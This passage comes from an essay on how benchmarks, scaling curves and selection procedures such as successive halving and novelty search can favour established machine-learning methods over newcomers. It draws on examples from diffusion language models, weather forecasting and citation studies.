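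Perplexity also doesn't measure some of the main attractions of diffusion models. They can produce thousands of tokens per second, and some can correct earlier mistakes. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) recounts that diffusion models trailed for years on perplexity, the field's standard measure, before closing much of the gap in 2024. Work on them continued throughout, and Google, Nvidia and the company Inception have since released diffusion language models.

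### Tuning, hardware and early adoption

When a new approach enters an established benchmark, researchers working on its rivals have already learned a great deal about that benchmark. Dehghani and colleagues describe researchers reusing the code, settings and even trained weights of earlier winners. Having more people working on the incumbent also gives it more chances at a lucky score. If two approaches are equally good and luck varies each entry's score with a standard deviation of one point, the best of 50 incumbent entries will lead a single newcomer entry by about 2.2 points on average.

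Organisers can reduce this advantage. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) introduced AlgoPerf, a contest that runs every entry on the same hardware, accounts for how much tuning each method needs, and includes randomly modified tasks to simulate new problems. Newcomers can also sometimes build on the work others have put into the incumbent. For example, Google made its diffusion model by continuing to train its autoregressive model Gemma.

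In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that ideas often win because they suit the available machines and software. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Ordinary processors are bad at this because all the data must pass through a narrow channel to and from memory, but graphics processors do many simple operations at once. In 2012, researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later, another group solved the same task with two cores and four graphics processors. Software also mattered, as many AI researchers worked until the mid-1990s in LISP and Prolog, which suit logic but are awkward for neural networks.

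Hardware now suits neural networks. Hooker gives the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together, as an example of a method this may have held back. It ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips specialised for the usual networks. A slow method processes fewer examples in a fixed time, so it may score low even if it learns as much from each one. Developing a new chip takes two to three years and typically costs $30 million to $80 million, so manufacturers build for methods that already have customers.

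As Hooker acknowledges, nobody can rerun history with different chips. Capsule networks may have had other faults. It is also hard to predict which new methods the hardware will hurt. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggested that chips built for Transformers might lead researchers to neglect text diffusion. But most text diffusion models use a Transformer, and Kuleshov and colleagues think these models make better use of parallel chips than autoregressive models do.

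All these advantages grow with use. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in a 1989 article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, how this can leave everyone with the worse of two technologies. In an example similar to his, approach A is worth 10 to its first user, and each user adds 0.1 by writing code or fixing faults. Approach B starts at 4 but gains 0.3 per user:

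A = 10 + 0.1n  B = 4 + 0.3n

where n is the number of people who have already adopted that approach. If everybody takes whichever is worth more at the time, nobody ever takes B. After 100 users A is worth 20, while B would have been worth 34. B needed only 30 users to draw level with where A would be at the same stage. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubted that this happens often, since someone who foresees the later gains can profit by paying for the early losses. In research, it depends on whether anyone does foresee them.

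### Different tasks, different winners

Dehghani and colleagues coined the term "benchmark lottery" after re-ranking existing results. They compared 55 models on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, using every possible set of four of its eight tasks. Across these 70 sets, six different models came first, and the top three places were filled in nearly 60 different ways. Rankings varied similarly on tests of image recognition and of learning to play games.

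This is evidence of instability more than of bias. Most of the 55 models were variations on the Transformer, and a small change can reorder methods that are nearly equal. A lead as large as the one on ImageNet in 2012 would survive most changes of task. The lottery matters more to a newcomer that has only just matched the incumbent, particularly if the newcomer is a specialist. Most benchmarks average over their tasks, so a model that is outstanding at three tasks and very poor at a fourth may rank below one that is mediocre at all four.

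### Ideas that need time to find a use

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) bring many of these complaints together in a position paper, *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*. They borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another. For example, some bones in the mammalian ear were once part of the jaw. Ideas can also find new uses, but only if someone keeps working on them in the meantime. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks make this less likely, and they call the loss an "exaptation tax". Researchers with large computing budgets have an advantage on leaderboards, others learn to choose problems where steady gains are possible, and nobody can write a test for a use that hasn't been thought of yet.

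Their best example is attention, a technique that lets a network give more weight to some words in a sentence than to others. It came from machine translation research, in a community that had kept its own problems and standards for decades. It became the basis of the Transformer, and AlphaFold 2 later used an adapted form of it to predict the shapes of proteins.

Lotfi and colleagues also use machine translation as their example of a delay. Mikel Forcada and Ramón Ñeco published a neural approach in 1997, but for years the field used statistical systems, which assemble translations from phrases in large collections of translated text. In 2014 Ilya Sutskever and colleagues tested a neural network on English-to-French translation. It scored 34.8 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations. A standard statistical system scored 33.3, and the best one scored 37.0. Google began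 switching to neural translation two years later. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that a newcomer has to present a new idea and compete with a mature system at the same time, so a change of approach has to wait until the newcomer can win almost at once.

Benchmarks can explain only part of those 17 years. BLEU did not exist until 2002, and the networks of 1997 were too small for anything beyond simple examples. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks did not prevent neural translation and eventually confirmed its value. They give no example of a promising neural project that lost its funding because of a low BLEU score, which would be much better evidence for their argument.

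The generative adversarial network, or GAN, is an even weaker example. It consists of two neural networks that improve by competing with each other, one generating images and the other trying to tell them from real ones. In the 2014 paper that introduced GANs, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues did not claim that their images were better than those of existing methods. One reviewer thought the paper might not be strong enough for NIPS, but the conference accepted it, so at least some of the people involved looked beyond the quality of the images. The paper later became one of the most cited in machine learning.

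GANs did not have low scores either. Like many diffusion language models, a GAN does not provide the probability that the usual measure requires, so Goodfellow and colleagues estimated it from the images their network produced, using a method they admitted was unreliable. On MNIST, the network scored 225 and the best of three rivals scored 214 (higher is better).

Lotfi and colleagues also say that support vector machines looked stronger than neural networks on the benchmarks of the 1990s, but this was not true of digit recognition. They answer the objection that nobody can observe abandoned innovations by arguing that conservationists protect species without knowing which will matter. They add that the range of topics in AI research has visibly stopped growing. This is a reasonable case for protecting alternative approaches as insurance, but deep learning's success could have narrowed the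 field regardless of benchmarks, and they acknowledge that other causes contributed.

### What public scores made possible

Funders still have to decide which research to support when there is no benchmark. Koch and Peterson describe how DARPA did this from the 1960s to the 1980s. It gave large grants to a few leading researchers, whose students were also "in", according to Edward Feigenbaum, one of the beneficiaries. In the 1980s some programme managers lacked the expertise to judge the work, so they watched whether speakers seemed confident or nervous and how the other grant-holders reacted. An unpopular idea from an unknown laboratory had little chance under this system.

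A public score let outsiders win without first persuading anyone, as researchers using hidden Markov models did in 1987. Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking later provided "the perfect soil" for deep learning. Researchers could now recognise a method as better without agreeing on a theory of intelligence or understanding why the method worked, which was a great advantage for neural networks that nobody could explain.

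Koch and Peterson also think that the same system later narrowed the field. From 2013, research on neural networks grew explosively while work on other methods stagnated. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes benchmarks and neural networks as reinforcing each other: benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large networks excelled, and the networks' opacity made them difficult to judge by anything else. Koch and Peterson also partly blame hardware, data and the interests of large companies. The history is therefore good evidence that benchmarks can help a newcomer take over, but weaker evidence that they stop the next one.

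Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, credits rapid progress to a combination of shared data, shared code and a common challenge. When all three are freely available, anyone can run the best existing method, change something and see at once whether it helps. If one is missing, progress slows. In the Netflix contest to predict film ratings, for instance, teams had common data and a common score but could not build directly on one another's code.

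Moritz Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked despite an obvious statistical objection. If thousands of people keep testing their methods on the same examples, they should end up with methods that suit only those examples. Dehghani and colleagues cite several studies that retested methods on fresh data or analysed past competitions and found less of this problem than theory predicts.

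The defence is strongest for an approach that is already good enough to win. A case with comparable scores from the beginning helps show how a benchmark affects an approach that is still far behind.

### Weather forecasting

Weather centres make forecasts by dividing the atmosphere into a grid and using the laws of physics to calculate how it will change. The incumbent, and the standard for comparison, is the physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which 35 countries support. The newcomers are neural networks that learn from past weather how one state of the atmosphere follows another. Most of them train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European centre made by combining observations with its physical model. The centre therefore supplied the data that most of the newcomers learn from and, in most comparisons, the data used to score their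 forecasts.

In 2020 Stephan Rasp and colleagues published *WeatherBench*, a benchmark for such networks. One of its main scores was already standard among forecasters. It uses the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, usually around 5.5 kilometres. The error is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual heights. Converted into metres, the errors five days ahead were roughly:

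| Forecast | Year | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Average weather for the time of year | | 83 m |
| Simple neural network | 2020 | 77 m |
| Very coarse physical model | | 76 m |
| Larger neural network | 2021 | 51 m |
| European centre's full physical model | | 34 m |
| Pangu-Weather (neural network) | 2022 | 30 m |

Grids and test conditions varied slightly, so small differences mean little. The first network's error was more than twice that of the full physical model and only slightly lower than that of a forecast that ignores the current weather. In 2021 Martin Schultz and colleagues, in *Can Deep Learning Beat Numerical Weather Prediction?*, thought that deep learning would need several fundamental breakthroughs to beat the physical models. Pangu-Weather, from the Chinese company Huawei, beat the full physical model the following year.

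Broader comparisons supported the result. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported that its network GraphCast was more accurate than the European centre's main single forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. GraphCast's successor, GenCast, produces many forecasts to show how likely different outcomes are. In 2024 it did better than the centre's own set of forecasts on 97 per cent of 1,320 such combinations.

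The networks still have weaknesses that the average error mostly hides. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that the European physical model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than the networks they tested, which tended to underestimate the margin by which a record would be broken. A group led by Y. Qiang Sun removed the strongest tropical cyclones from a network's training data, and the network then failed to predict storms of that strength. Massimo Bonavita of the European centre showed in 2024 that several networks produce forecasts with too little small-scale detail and with winds that do not properly match the pressure.

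Scoring by squared error favours blurred forecasts. Suppose a storm will lower the pressure by 10 units at one of two places, each equally likely. A forecaster who picks one place has a total squared error of 0 if right and 200 if wrong, or 100 on average. A forecaster who predicts a drop of 5 at both places always has an error of 50, and so scores better with a forecast of weather that will not happen. Networks trained to minimise squared error learn to blur their forecasts in this way, whereas a single run of a physical model produces a definite storm. In this respect the incumbents' own measure favoured the newcomers. GenCast's lead is more convincing because it produces sharp individual forecasts.

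The European centre began running a neural network in its regular service in February 2025. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration followed in December, with a system that needs about 0.3 per cent of the computing its physical model uses for a forecast. The agency reported that the new system was better at predicting the paths of tropical cyclones but worse at predicting their strength. In 2026 both kinds of model are used side by side, and the neural networks generally still rely on a physical model to work out the starting state of the atmosphere.

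### When a benchmark is neutral enough

A benchmark score alone does not support larger conclusions, so Freiesleben and Zezulka advise researchers to state the extra assumptions they rely on and look for evidence for and against them. Whether a benchmark is neutral enough therefore depends on what someone wants to conclude from it.

WeatherBench is close to neutral for deciding which method to use now. People cared about the height of pressure surfaces before anyone trained a network to predict it, and both neural networks and physics-based models can predict it, however they work internally. Perplexity is less neutral because some models can only give a bound on it and others can't give a value at all. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) recommends that papers state whether they report an exact value or a bound, and whether the models used the same data. Also comparing finished texts, and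 the time and money needed to produce them, would be fairer still.

The comparison should also give both sides similar hardware and tuning time, or at least report the difference, and the result should hold under a reasonable change of tasks. The benchmark must leave room for improvement too. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and found that nearly half no longer reliably separated the best models. A newcomer could be much better than the incumbent without such a test showing it.

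If the remaining biases favour the incumbent, a newcomer's win is especially strong evidence because it came in spite of them. A loss is harder to interpret, since the metric or a lack of tuning may be the only reason for it. But the direction of the bias needs to be checked first, as the blurred weather forecasts show.

Even an unbiased benchmark would not make a current score enough to decide what to work on. The simple network of 2020 lost to the physical model in a reasonably fair test, with an error of 77 metres against the physical model's 34. A funder who stopped because of that result would have given up less than three years before Pangu-Weather.

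## When early scores predict later ones and when they mislead

Nobody could tell from the simple weather network's 2020 score how fast such networks would improve. To find out, a funder would have had to measure how each method's error falls with more data and computing. Such measurements can identify a future winner, but they are expensive and easy to misread.

### Error curves that cross

For many methods in machine learning, the error E falls roughly as a power of the computing C that researchers spend on training:

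E = a·C^(−b)

Here a is the error at C = 1, and b determines how fast the error falls. Each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the error by 10^(−b), which is about 0.79 if b is 0.1 and 0.63 if b is 0.2. Suppose an incumbent's error is C^(−0.1) and a newcomer's is 4·C^(−0.2), in units that allow errors above 1.

| Computing | Incumbent's error | Newcomer's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
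| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 1 million | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 billion | 0.13 | 0.06 |

The newcomer has twice the incumbent's error at 1,000, the same error near a million and half the error at a billion. With subscripts N for the newcomer and I for the incumbent, the curves cross at

C* = (a_N / a_I)^(1/(b_N − b_I)) = 4^10 ≈ 1.05 million

If the curves keep their shape, any newcomer with the larger b will eventually overtake the incumbent, as the second premise of the pruning argument requires. But someone has to fund training runs beyond C* for this to be observed.

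A different newcomer, with an error of 2·C^(−0.1), would also score 1.00 at a budget of 1,000, but its error would be twice the incumbent's at every budget. A single comparison at 1,000 cannot distinguish it from the newcomer that eventually wins, so the third premise is right about single scores. At 10,000, its error is 0.80 and the eventual winner's is 0.63, so the difference begins to show. Laudan's advice to look at the rate of progress works here if progress is measured against computing instead of time.

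### Forecasting the crossing

Both curves are straight lines on logarithmic scales, because log E = log a − b·log C. If measurements were exact, two budgets per method would be enough to determine each line. The newcomer's errors at budgets of 1,000 and 10,000 are 1.005 and 0.634, so b = log₁₀(1.005/0.634) = 0.2.

Real measurements vary from run to run. If the newcomer's measured error at 10,000 were 10 per cent too high, its estimated b would fall to 0.16, and the forecast crossing would move from one million to about 140 million. If it were 10 per cent too low, the forecast would be about 120,000. Taking the second measurement at 100,000 instead narrows the range to between 290,000 and 6.4 million, but requires a run ten times as large.

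The line may also bend. Scaling formulas usually include a floor, which is an error that no amount of computing removes. A common form is

L = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss (the error that training minimises), N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data and L∞ is the floor. A floor of 0.07 would raise the example newcomer's errors at 1,000 and 10,000 only slightly, to 1.07 and 0.70. Someone who drew a straight line through those two points would forecast a crossing near 9 million. In fact, if the incumbent had no floor, the newcomer would never catch up. It would come closest at about a billion, with an error still 6 per cent higher than the incumbent's.

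Even large laboratories have disagreed about fitted slopes. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for high-energy physicists, recounts a well-known case. The first scaling study of large language models concluded that the best number of weights grows as C^0.73, where C is the amount of training compute, while the later analysis behind the model Chinchilla concluded that it grows as C^0.5. With a hundred times more compute, the best model would be about 29 times larger under the first result and 10 times larger under the second.

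*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) tested how well scaling formulas predict the results of runs that used more computing than the runs they were fitted to. The Chinchilla formula's prediction error was about 14 times as large on MNIST as on the Chinchilla study's own language models. On TinyStories, a collection of simple stories for training small language models, a variant of the formula roughly halved the error. A forecast can therefore depend heavily on which formula the forecaster chooses.

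Some learning curves do not fit any simple formula. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) measured how the errors of 28 methods change with the amount of training data on 265 datasets, most of them modest-sized tables of figures. In about 14 per cent of the curves, more data made the error worse or the improvement did not slow down in the usual way. The share was 1.5 per cent for decision trees and 28 per cent for a simple kind of neural network, and some of those networks improved suddenly after a long flat stretch. The paper also notes that extrapolating learning curves often works no better than choosing whichever method is ahead at the last measured point. Trends are therefore reliable only when the measurements cover a wide range of budgets.

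Those measurements take a lot of computing because a fair comparison needs good settings at every budget. According to *How to scale your HEP ML models*, each training length needs its own run, with its own step size and number of examples per step, so following one run as it gets longer is not enough. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compared three language-model architectures at seven sizes, with five amounts of data for each size, or 35 combinations per architecture. *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2025) saved computing by using a training schedule that allows results for smaller budgets to be taken from partway through the longest run.

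*ArchSpace* (2026) sets out a standard procedure for testing new language-model architectures at five compute budgets, from 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations. If a new architecture is similar to its baseline, researchers can reuse the baseline's settings and train one model per budget. An unfamiliar design needs its own search for good settings, so the architectures that differ most from the baseline also take the most computation to test fairly.

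### Rival methods at several scales

Recent comparisons contain examples of leads that shrink, leads that last and leads that grow. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compared several designs for language models. Loop-2 passes the text through the same layers twice, and Untied-2 gives the second pass its own weights. Their best losses at three budgets, and those of the standard design, were:

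| Design | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.270 | 3.110 | 3.003 |
| Loop-2 | 3.244 | 3.085 | 2.964 |
| Untied-2 | 3.230 | 3.073 | 2.961 |

Untied-2 is the best at every budget, but its lead over Loop-2 falls from 0.014 to 0.012 and then to 0.003, while Loop-2's lead over the standard design grows from 0.026 to 0.039. For a much larger model, someone might reasonably choose Loop-2 over Untied-2 even though it has trailed at every budget so far. However, nearly all of the change comes from the last budget, and three budgets are too few to rule out chance.

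More evidence comes from optimisers, the rules by which training turns gradients into weight changes. AdamW is the standard one for language models, but researchers have proposed many alternatives that they say train models faster. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 carefully tuned optimisers. Much of the reported advantage over AdamW disappeared, because earlier comparisons had tuned AdamW badly. The best alternatives were still faster, but their lead shrank as models grew, and at 1.2 billion weights they were only 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. The rankings also often changed during training.

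*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests an explanation. A better optimiser may really increase b in medium-sized models, but the gain may fade, possibly to zero, as larger models become better at learning features on their own. If so, even a perfectly measured slope would give the wrong forecast, because the slope changes as models grow.

*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) adds that model size and length of training have separate effects. The optimiser Muon leads in some short comparisons, while other optimisers do better when each weight has more training data. A method may therefore look good on small models but poor in long runs, or the reverse. The survey recommends testing a grid of model sizes and training lengths, and warns that short trial runs can mislead even if the trial model has the right architecture.

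Other early advantages persist as models grow. *ARO* (2026) introduced an optimiser and found that Muon needed 1.1 to 1.15 times as much compute to match it on models with 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. The saving was slightly larger at lower losses. *OmniOpt* (2026) found that two small changes to Muon helped at both 350 million and a billion weights. Their gains partly added up on standard Transformers, but the changes interfered with each other on Gated DeltaNet, which replaces attention with a mechanism that needs less compute. A result from an established architecture may therefore not carry over to a new one of the same size.

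Chemistry has a case similar to the example newcomer's steep curve. Neural force fields are networks that predict the forces on atoms, and some have a symmetry built in, so that rotating a molecule rotates the predicted forces with it. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) found that these symmetric architectures need more compute per pass. But within one such architecture, the versions with more elaborate geometric features had better scaling exponents, meaning their error fell faster as they were scaled up.

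Most of these comparisons are between variations on the incumbent approach, so they are weak evidence about radically new ones. In the optimiser studies, the usual mistake was to overestimate new methods because of small runs and poorly tuned baselines. Researchers who select by small runs would waste effort on such methods, as well as reject methods that do well only in larger runs.

### Successive halving

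Automated systems often have to choose among many candidates without being able to test them all in full. Successive halving is a popular way of doing this. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, analysed how it works when scores improve at unknown speeds. The procedure is:

1. Give every candidate the same small budget.
2. Rank the candidates by their current error and drop the worse half.
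3. Give each survivor twice as much additional budget as in the round before.
4. Repeat from step 2 until one candidate remains.

Each round uses the same total budget, because half as many candidates each receive twice as much. Suppose 16 candidates enter: the example newcomer, seven variants of the incumbent with errors close to C^(−0.1), and eight poor ideas that do worse than the newcomer. Each starts with a budget of 1,000.

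| Round | Candidates | Total budget of each | Incumbent's error | Newcomer's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 3,000 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 4 | 7,000 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 2 | 15,000 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The newcomer places eighth in the first round and just survives. The procedure drops it in the second, where it is last of eight. The remaining figures in its column show what it would have scored. Even if it had reached the final, it would have lost clearly, since the whole procedure uses 64,000 and the curves cross at a million. Its rapid improvement makes no difference, because the ranking uses only current errors.

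Jamieson and Talwalkar proved that a large enough budget guarantees the right result. Suppose one candidate will finish with an error of 0.10 and another with 0.20. Once each is within 0.05 of its final error, half the difference between them, the better candidate can no longer be behind. For n candidates, numbered from the best final error to the worst, the procedure keeps the eventual winner if the total budget B satisfies

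B > 2⌈log₂ n⌉ · maxᵢ i(1 + tᵢ)

The maximum is over all candidates except the winner, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The number tᵢ is the budget after which every candidate's error stays within a certain distance of its final value. That distance is half the gap between the final errors of candidate i and the winner.

If the errors at a budget of a billion count as final, the newcomer in the example finishes at 0.063 and the incumbent at 0.126, so half the gap is 0.031. The newcomer's error comes within 0.031 of its final value only after a budget of about 135 million. With eight candidates at or above the incumbent's level, the formula requires a total of at least 8.6 billion, more than half the budget needed to train all 16 candidates to the end. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. An initial budget of a little over a million each would have been enough here, but nobody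 could know that without already knowing the curves.

Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that if we know only that scores will eventually settle, and not how fast, we can never rule out that a given candidate is the best. This is a mathematical version of Feyerabend's question about waiting a little longer. They used their procedure to choose settings for a single learning method, and typically reached comparable accuracy about ten times faster than with standard alternatives.

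How well successive halving works depends on how often the learning curves cross. Yan and colleagues ran it on two groups of five learning methods, with more training data in each round. In the group whose curves rarely crossed, it almost always chose the best or second-best method. In the group whose curves often crossed, it did so less often, and the chosen method's final error tended to be further from the best. A research agent can therefore use such a procedure fairly safely to tune one approach, but not to choose between an old approach and a new one.

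### Deceptive objectives and novelty search

The example newcomer's error falls with every increase in budget, so a patient observer could in principle foresee its success. Sometimes, however, scores must get worse before a search can reach its goal. Pulling your fingers out of a Chinese finger trap only tightens it, so you have to push them further in first. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) uses this example to explain deceptive objectives, which steer a search away from the solution when it tries to improve its score.

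Lehman and Stanley tested the idea with a simulated robot in a maze. A small neural network steered the robot, using six sensors for distance to the walls and four for the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm produced the networks by repeatedly making random changes to the higher-scoring ones and gradually adding units and connections. In one set of runs, a network scored higher the closer its robot finished to the goal. This score could mislead the search because dead ends in the maze led towards the goal, and in the harder maze the search had to pass through much worse scores to find the real route.

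In the other set of runs, they used novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards a robot for finishing where others have not. If x is the robot's final position, its score is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest final positions among the current robots and an archive of earlier, unusual ones. A robot that gets stuck in a familiar dead end scores low, however close it is to the goal. The search gradually spreads through the maze until a robot happens to reach the goal.

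| Maze | Solved when selecting for closeness | Solved when selecting for novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 runs |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

In the hard maze, selecting for closeness to the goal was no better than selecting at random, which solved it in 4 of 40 runs. When novelty search succeeded, it needed about 35,000 trials on average, while runs that selected for closeness usually failed even after 250,000. In the medium maze, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search was three times as fast. Simulated two-legged robots trained with novelty search walked 4.0 metres on average, compared with 2.9 metres in runs that selected for distance.

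These results show that a reasonable score can be worse than useless as a guide, which is a stronger claim than the third premise. But Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive, and nobody knows how many research problems are like it. The open maze also shows that novelty search depends on limits to where the robots can go. Once they could leave the maze, they could always reach a new position by wandering off in a slightly different direction, without learning to get round walls. The difference between 5 and 2 successes in 100 could easily be chance.

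The size of the search space does not by itself determine how well novelty search works. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot by 200 positions along its path instead of one, novelty search still solved the enclosed maze about as quickly. It did much worse, succeeding in 11 of 40 runs, when they described each robot only by its distance from the goal. That description does not distinguish a robot in a dead end from one on the right path that is equally far away.

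Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, argue that a good description groups candidates whose descendants have similar prospects and separates those whose descendants do not. Choosing one takes some knowledge of which features matter, though not of how they matter. A funder who wants "different" research faces the same difficulty, because projects can differ in their vocabulary or in their chances of producing useful results.

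Later work mostly confirms that novelty search needs limits on what it explores. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) reports that it gets lost in unrestricted domains and has a human guide it. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) warns that it can perform poorly when the behaviour space is very large or has irrelevant dimensions, and adds the ordinary objective back in. A theoretical paper, *Novelty search*, argues that in the long run the method behaves like drawing behaviours at random, each with equal probability. That is useful when there are a few hundred behaviours to cover, but ten independent features with ten values each give 10 billion possible behaviours, of which 250,000 trials would cover at most 0.0025 per cent.

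Novelty search still works well in a suitable setting. *BEACON* (2024) describes a version designed to need few trials. This version was the only method tested that solved a deceptive maze in every repetition, and it did better than a search guided by reward. Here, too, novelty meant a new final position in the maze.

Evidence from language models is less encouraging. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) studied searches in which a language model repeatedly proposes improved solutions to a problem. Models that produced more novel solutions did not get better results, while models that frequently made small improvements did. This suggests that novelty alone adds little, though it does not refute Lehman and Stanley, because the searches still aimed at a score.

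Rewarding novelty alone would be a poor rule for research, because anyone can invent endless new architectures that do not work. It is more practical to reward novelty only among candidates that meet a minimum standard, as Lehman and Stanley proposed in later work. Some research agents keep archives of varied solutions for similar reasons. The minimum standard must be low enough for a newcomer with twice the incumbent's error to pass.

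### Newcomers that never caught up

Judging newcomers by the success of neural networks, the LSTM and the weather networks is survivorship bias, because the sample leaves out the newcomers that failed. If 20 of 1,000 newcomers succeed and historians write only about those 20, readers will see only newcomers that deserved patience.

Some alternatives to the standard Transformer in language modelling did not catch up with it. The Performer replaces attention with an approximation whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text, not its square. Lightweight convolutions combine each word only with its neighbours, and ALBERT saves memory by using the same weights in every layer. According to *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), such alternatives sometimes beat the Transformer at a particular size, but the Performer and lightweight convolutions improved inconsistently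 as they grew, and ALBERT's scaling trend was negative. The Transformer scaled best overall, which the survey gives as a reason most large language models have kept a fairly standard design.

Researchers were probably right to give up on these designs as replacements for the Transformer, but the ideas behind them are still in use. Gated DeltaNet belongs to the same broad family as the Performer, and Loop-2 reuses weights somewhat like ALBERT does. Researchers also put far less work into these three designs than into the Transformer, so the three cases don't show how often a new design fails after a long and serious effort.

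Citation records include failures, so they can help estimate how often neglected work turns out to matter. In *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, Glänzel and Garfield (2004) looked at 450,000 papers from 1980. Only 60, or about 1.3 in 10,000, were "sleeping beauties", which were rarely cited for five years and then highly cited over the next 15.

The share of neglected papers that later gain recognition depends on how one defines neglect and recognition. *The occurrence of ‘Sleeping Beauty’ publications in medical research* (van Raan, Winnink and Bornmann, 2019) considered medical papers that averaged at most one citation a year for five years. About 1 in 800 averaged at least five citations a year over the next five years. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) looked at 989,205 physics papers that nobody cited for five years. Of these, 52, or 1 in 19,000, then averaged at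 least five citations a year for two years.

*Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) objects to such thresholds. Its method draws a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year. For each year, it divides the shortfall below that line by the citations the paper received (or by 1 if it received none), and adds up the results. A paper with no citations for ten years and 20 in the next would score 90, and one whose citations rose steadily would score 0. Ke and colleagues found a continuous range of scores among 22 million papers, with no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and the rest, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional.

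The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since Ke and colleagues also found that the vast majority of papers have low scores. They are right that there is no single base rate, because the rate depends on how long the delay and how large the success must be to count. They also found that the most extreme sleeping beauties often became important in a different field, so the benchmarks of their original field would not have shown their value.

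Bornmann, Ye and Ye (2018), in *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets*, asked whether late successes have anything in common. Among 5.37 million papers from 1980 to 1990, they found 2,130 that drew a burst of citations soon after publication and 315 that drew one only after a long delay. They compared properties such as the number of pages and concluded that delayed recognition is probably unpredictable. They did not assess the ideas in the papers, so an expert reader might still predict it better.

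Citations are an imperfect substitute for the missing record of approaches. They measure attention, so a good idea that nobody noticed counts as a failure, and the true share of neglected papers that are valuable may be higher. An uncited paper has also received much less effort than an approach that a laboratory has worked on for five years. The figures make it implausible that most neglected ideas are future successes, but the second premise requires only that some newcomers would overtake, which is compatible with even a low rate.

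### The price of patience

How much patience is justified depends on the base rate, the quality of the available test and the value of a success. Suppose 20 of 1,000 newcomers would succeed if each got a full trial. Trying them all would take 50 trials per success, so each success must be worth at least 50 trials for the programme to break even.

Now suppose a quick test passes 14 of the 20 future successes and 98 of the 980 others.

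| | Try everything | Try those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Full trials | 1,000 | 112 |
| Successes | 20 | 14 |
| Trials per success | 50 | 8 |
| Successes lost | 0 | 6 |

Trying only the newcomers that pass the test raises the chance that a trial will succeed from 2 per cent to 12.5 per cent, although seven of every eight still fail. If each test takes a twentieth of the effort of a full trial, the tests add the equivalent of 50 trials. Counting that effort, each success takes the equivalent of about 11.6 trials instead of 8, still far fewer than the 50 needed without the test.

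If early scores did not predict later success, the test would pass both groups at the same rate. At a 10 per cent pass rate, it would pass 2 future successes and 98 others, so the funder would still need 50 trials per success and would save money only by doing less research. In a field full of deceptive objectives, the test could be worse than random choice, because it would mostly pass newcomers heading for a dead end.

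Even the good test is not always worth using. The 888 newcomers it rejects include 6 future successes, or one per 148 trials, so rejecting them is right if a success is worth less than 148 trials. If a success is worth 1,000 trials, trying every newcomer yields a net gain equivalent to 19,000 trials, compared with 13,888 for using the test, before subtracting the effort of testing. A new approach that transforms a whole field may well be worth that much, unlike a slightly better optimiser.

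The base rate matters just as much. If only 1 new approach in 1,000 would succeed, a test with the same pass rates would leave about 144 to try for each success. Nobody has measured the actual rate in machine learning.

These calculations assume that the funder can afford 1,000 trials. A funder that can afford only 112 should expect about two successes if it chooses trials at random and 14 if it uses the test. A tight budget therefore justifies strict selection, even if some of the rejected newcomers would have been very valuable.

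## What automated research keeps and discards

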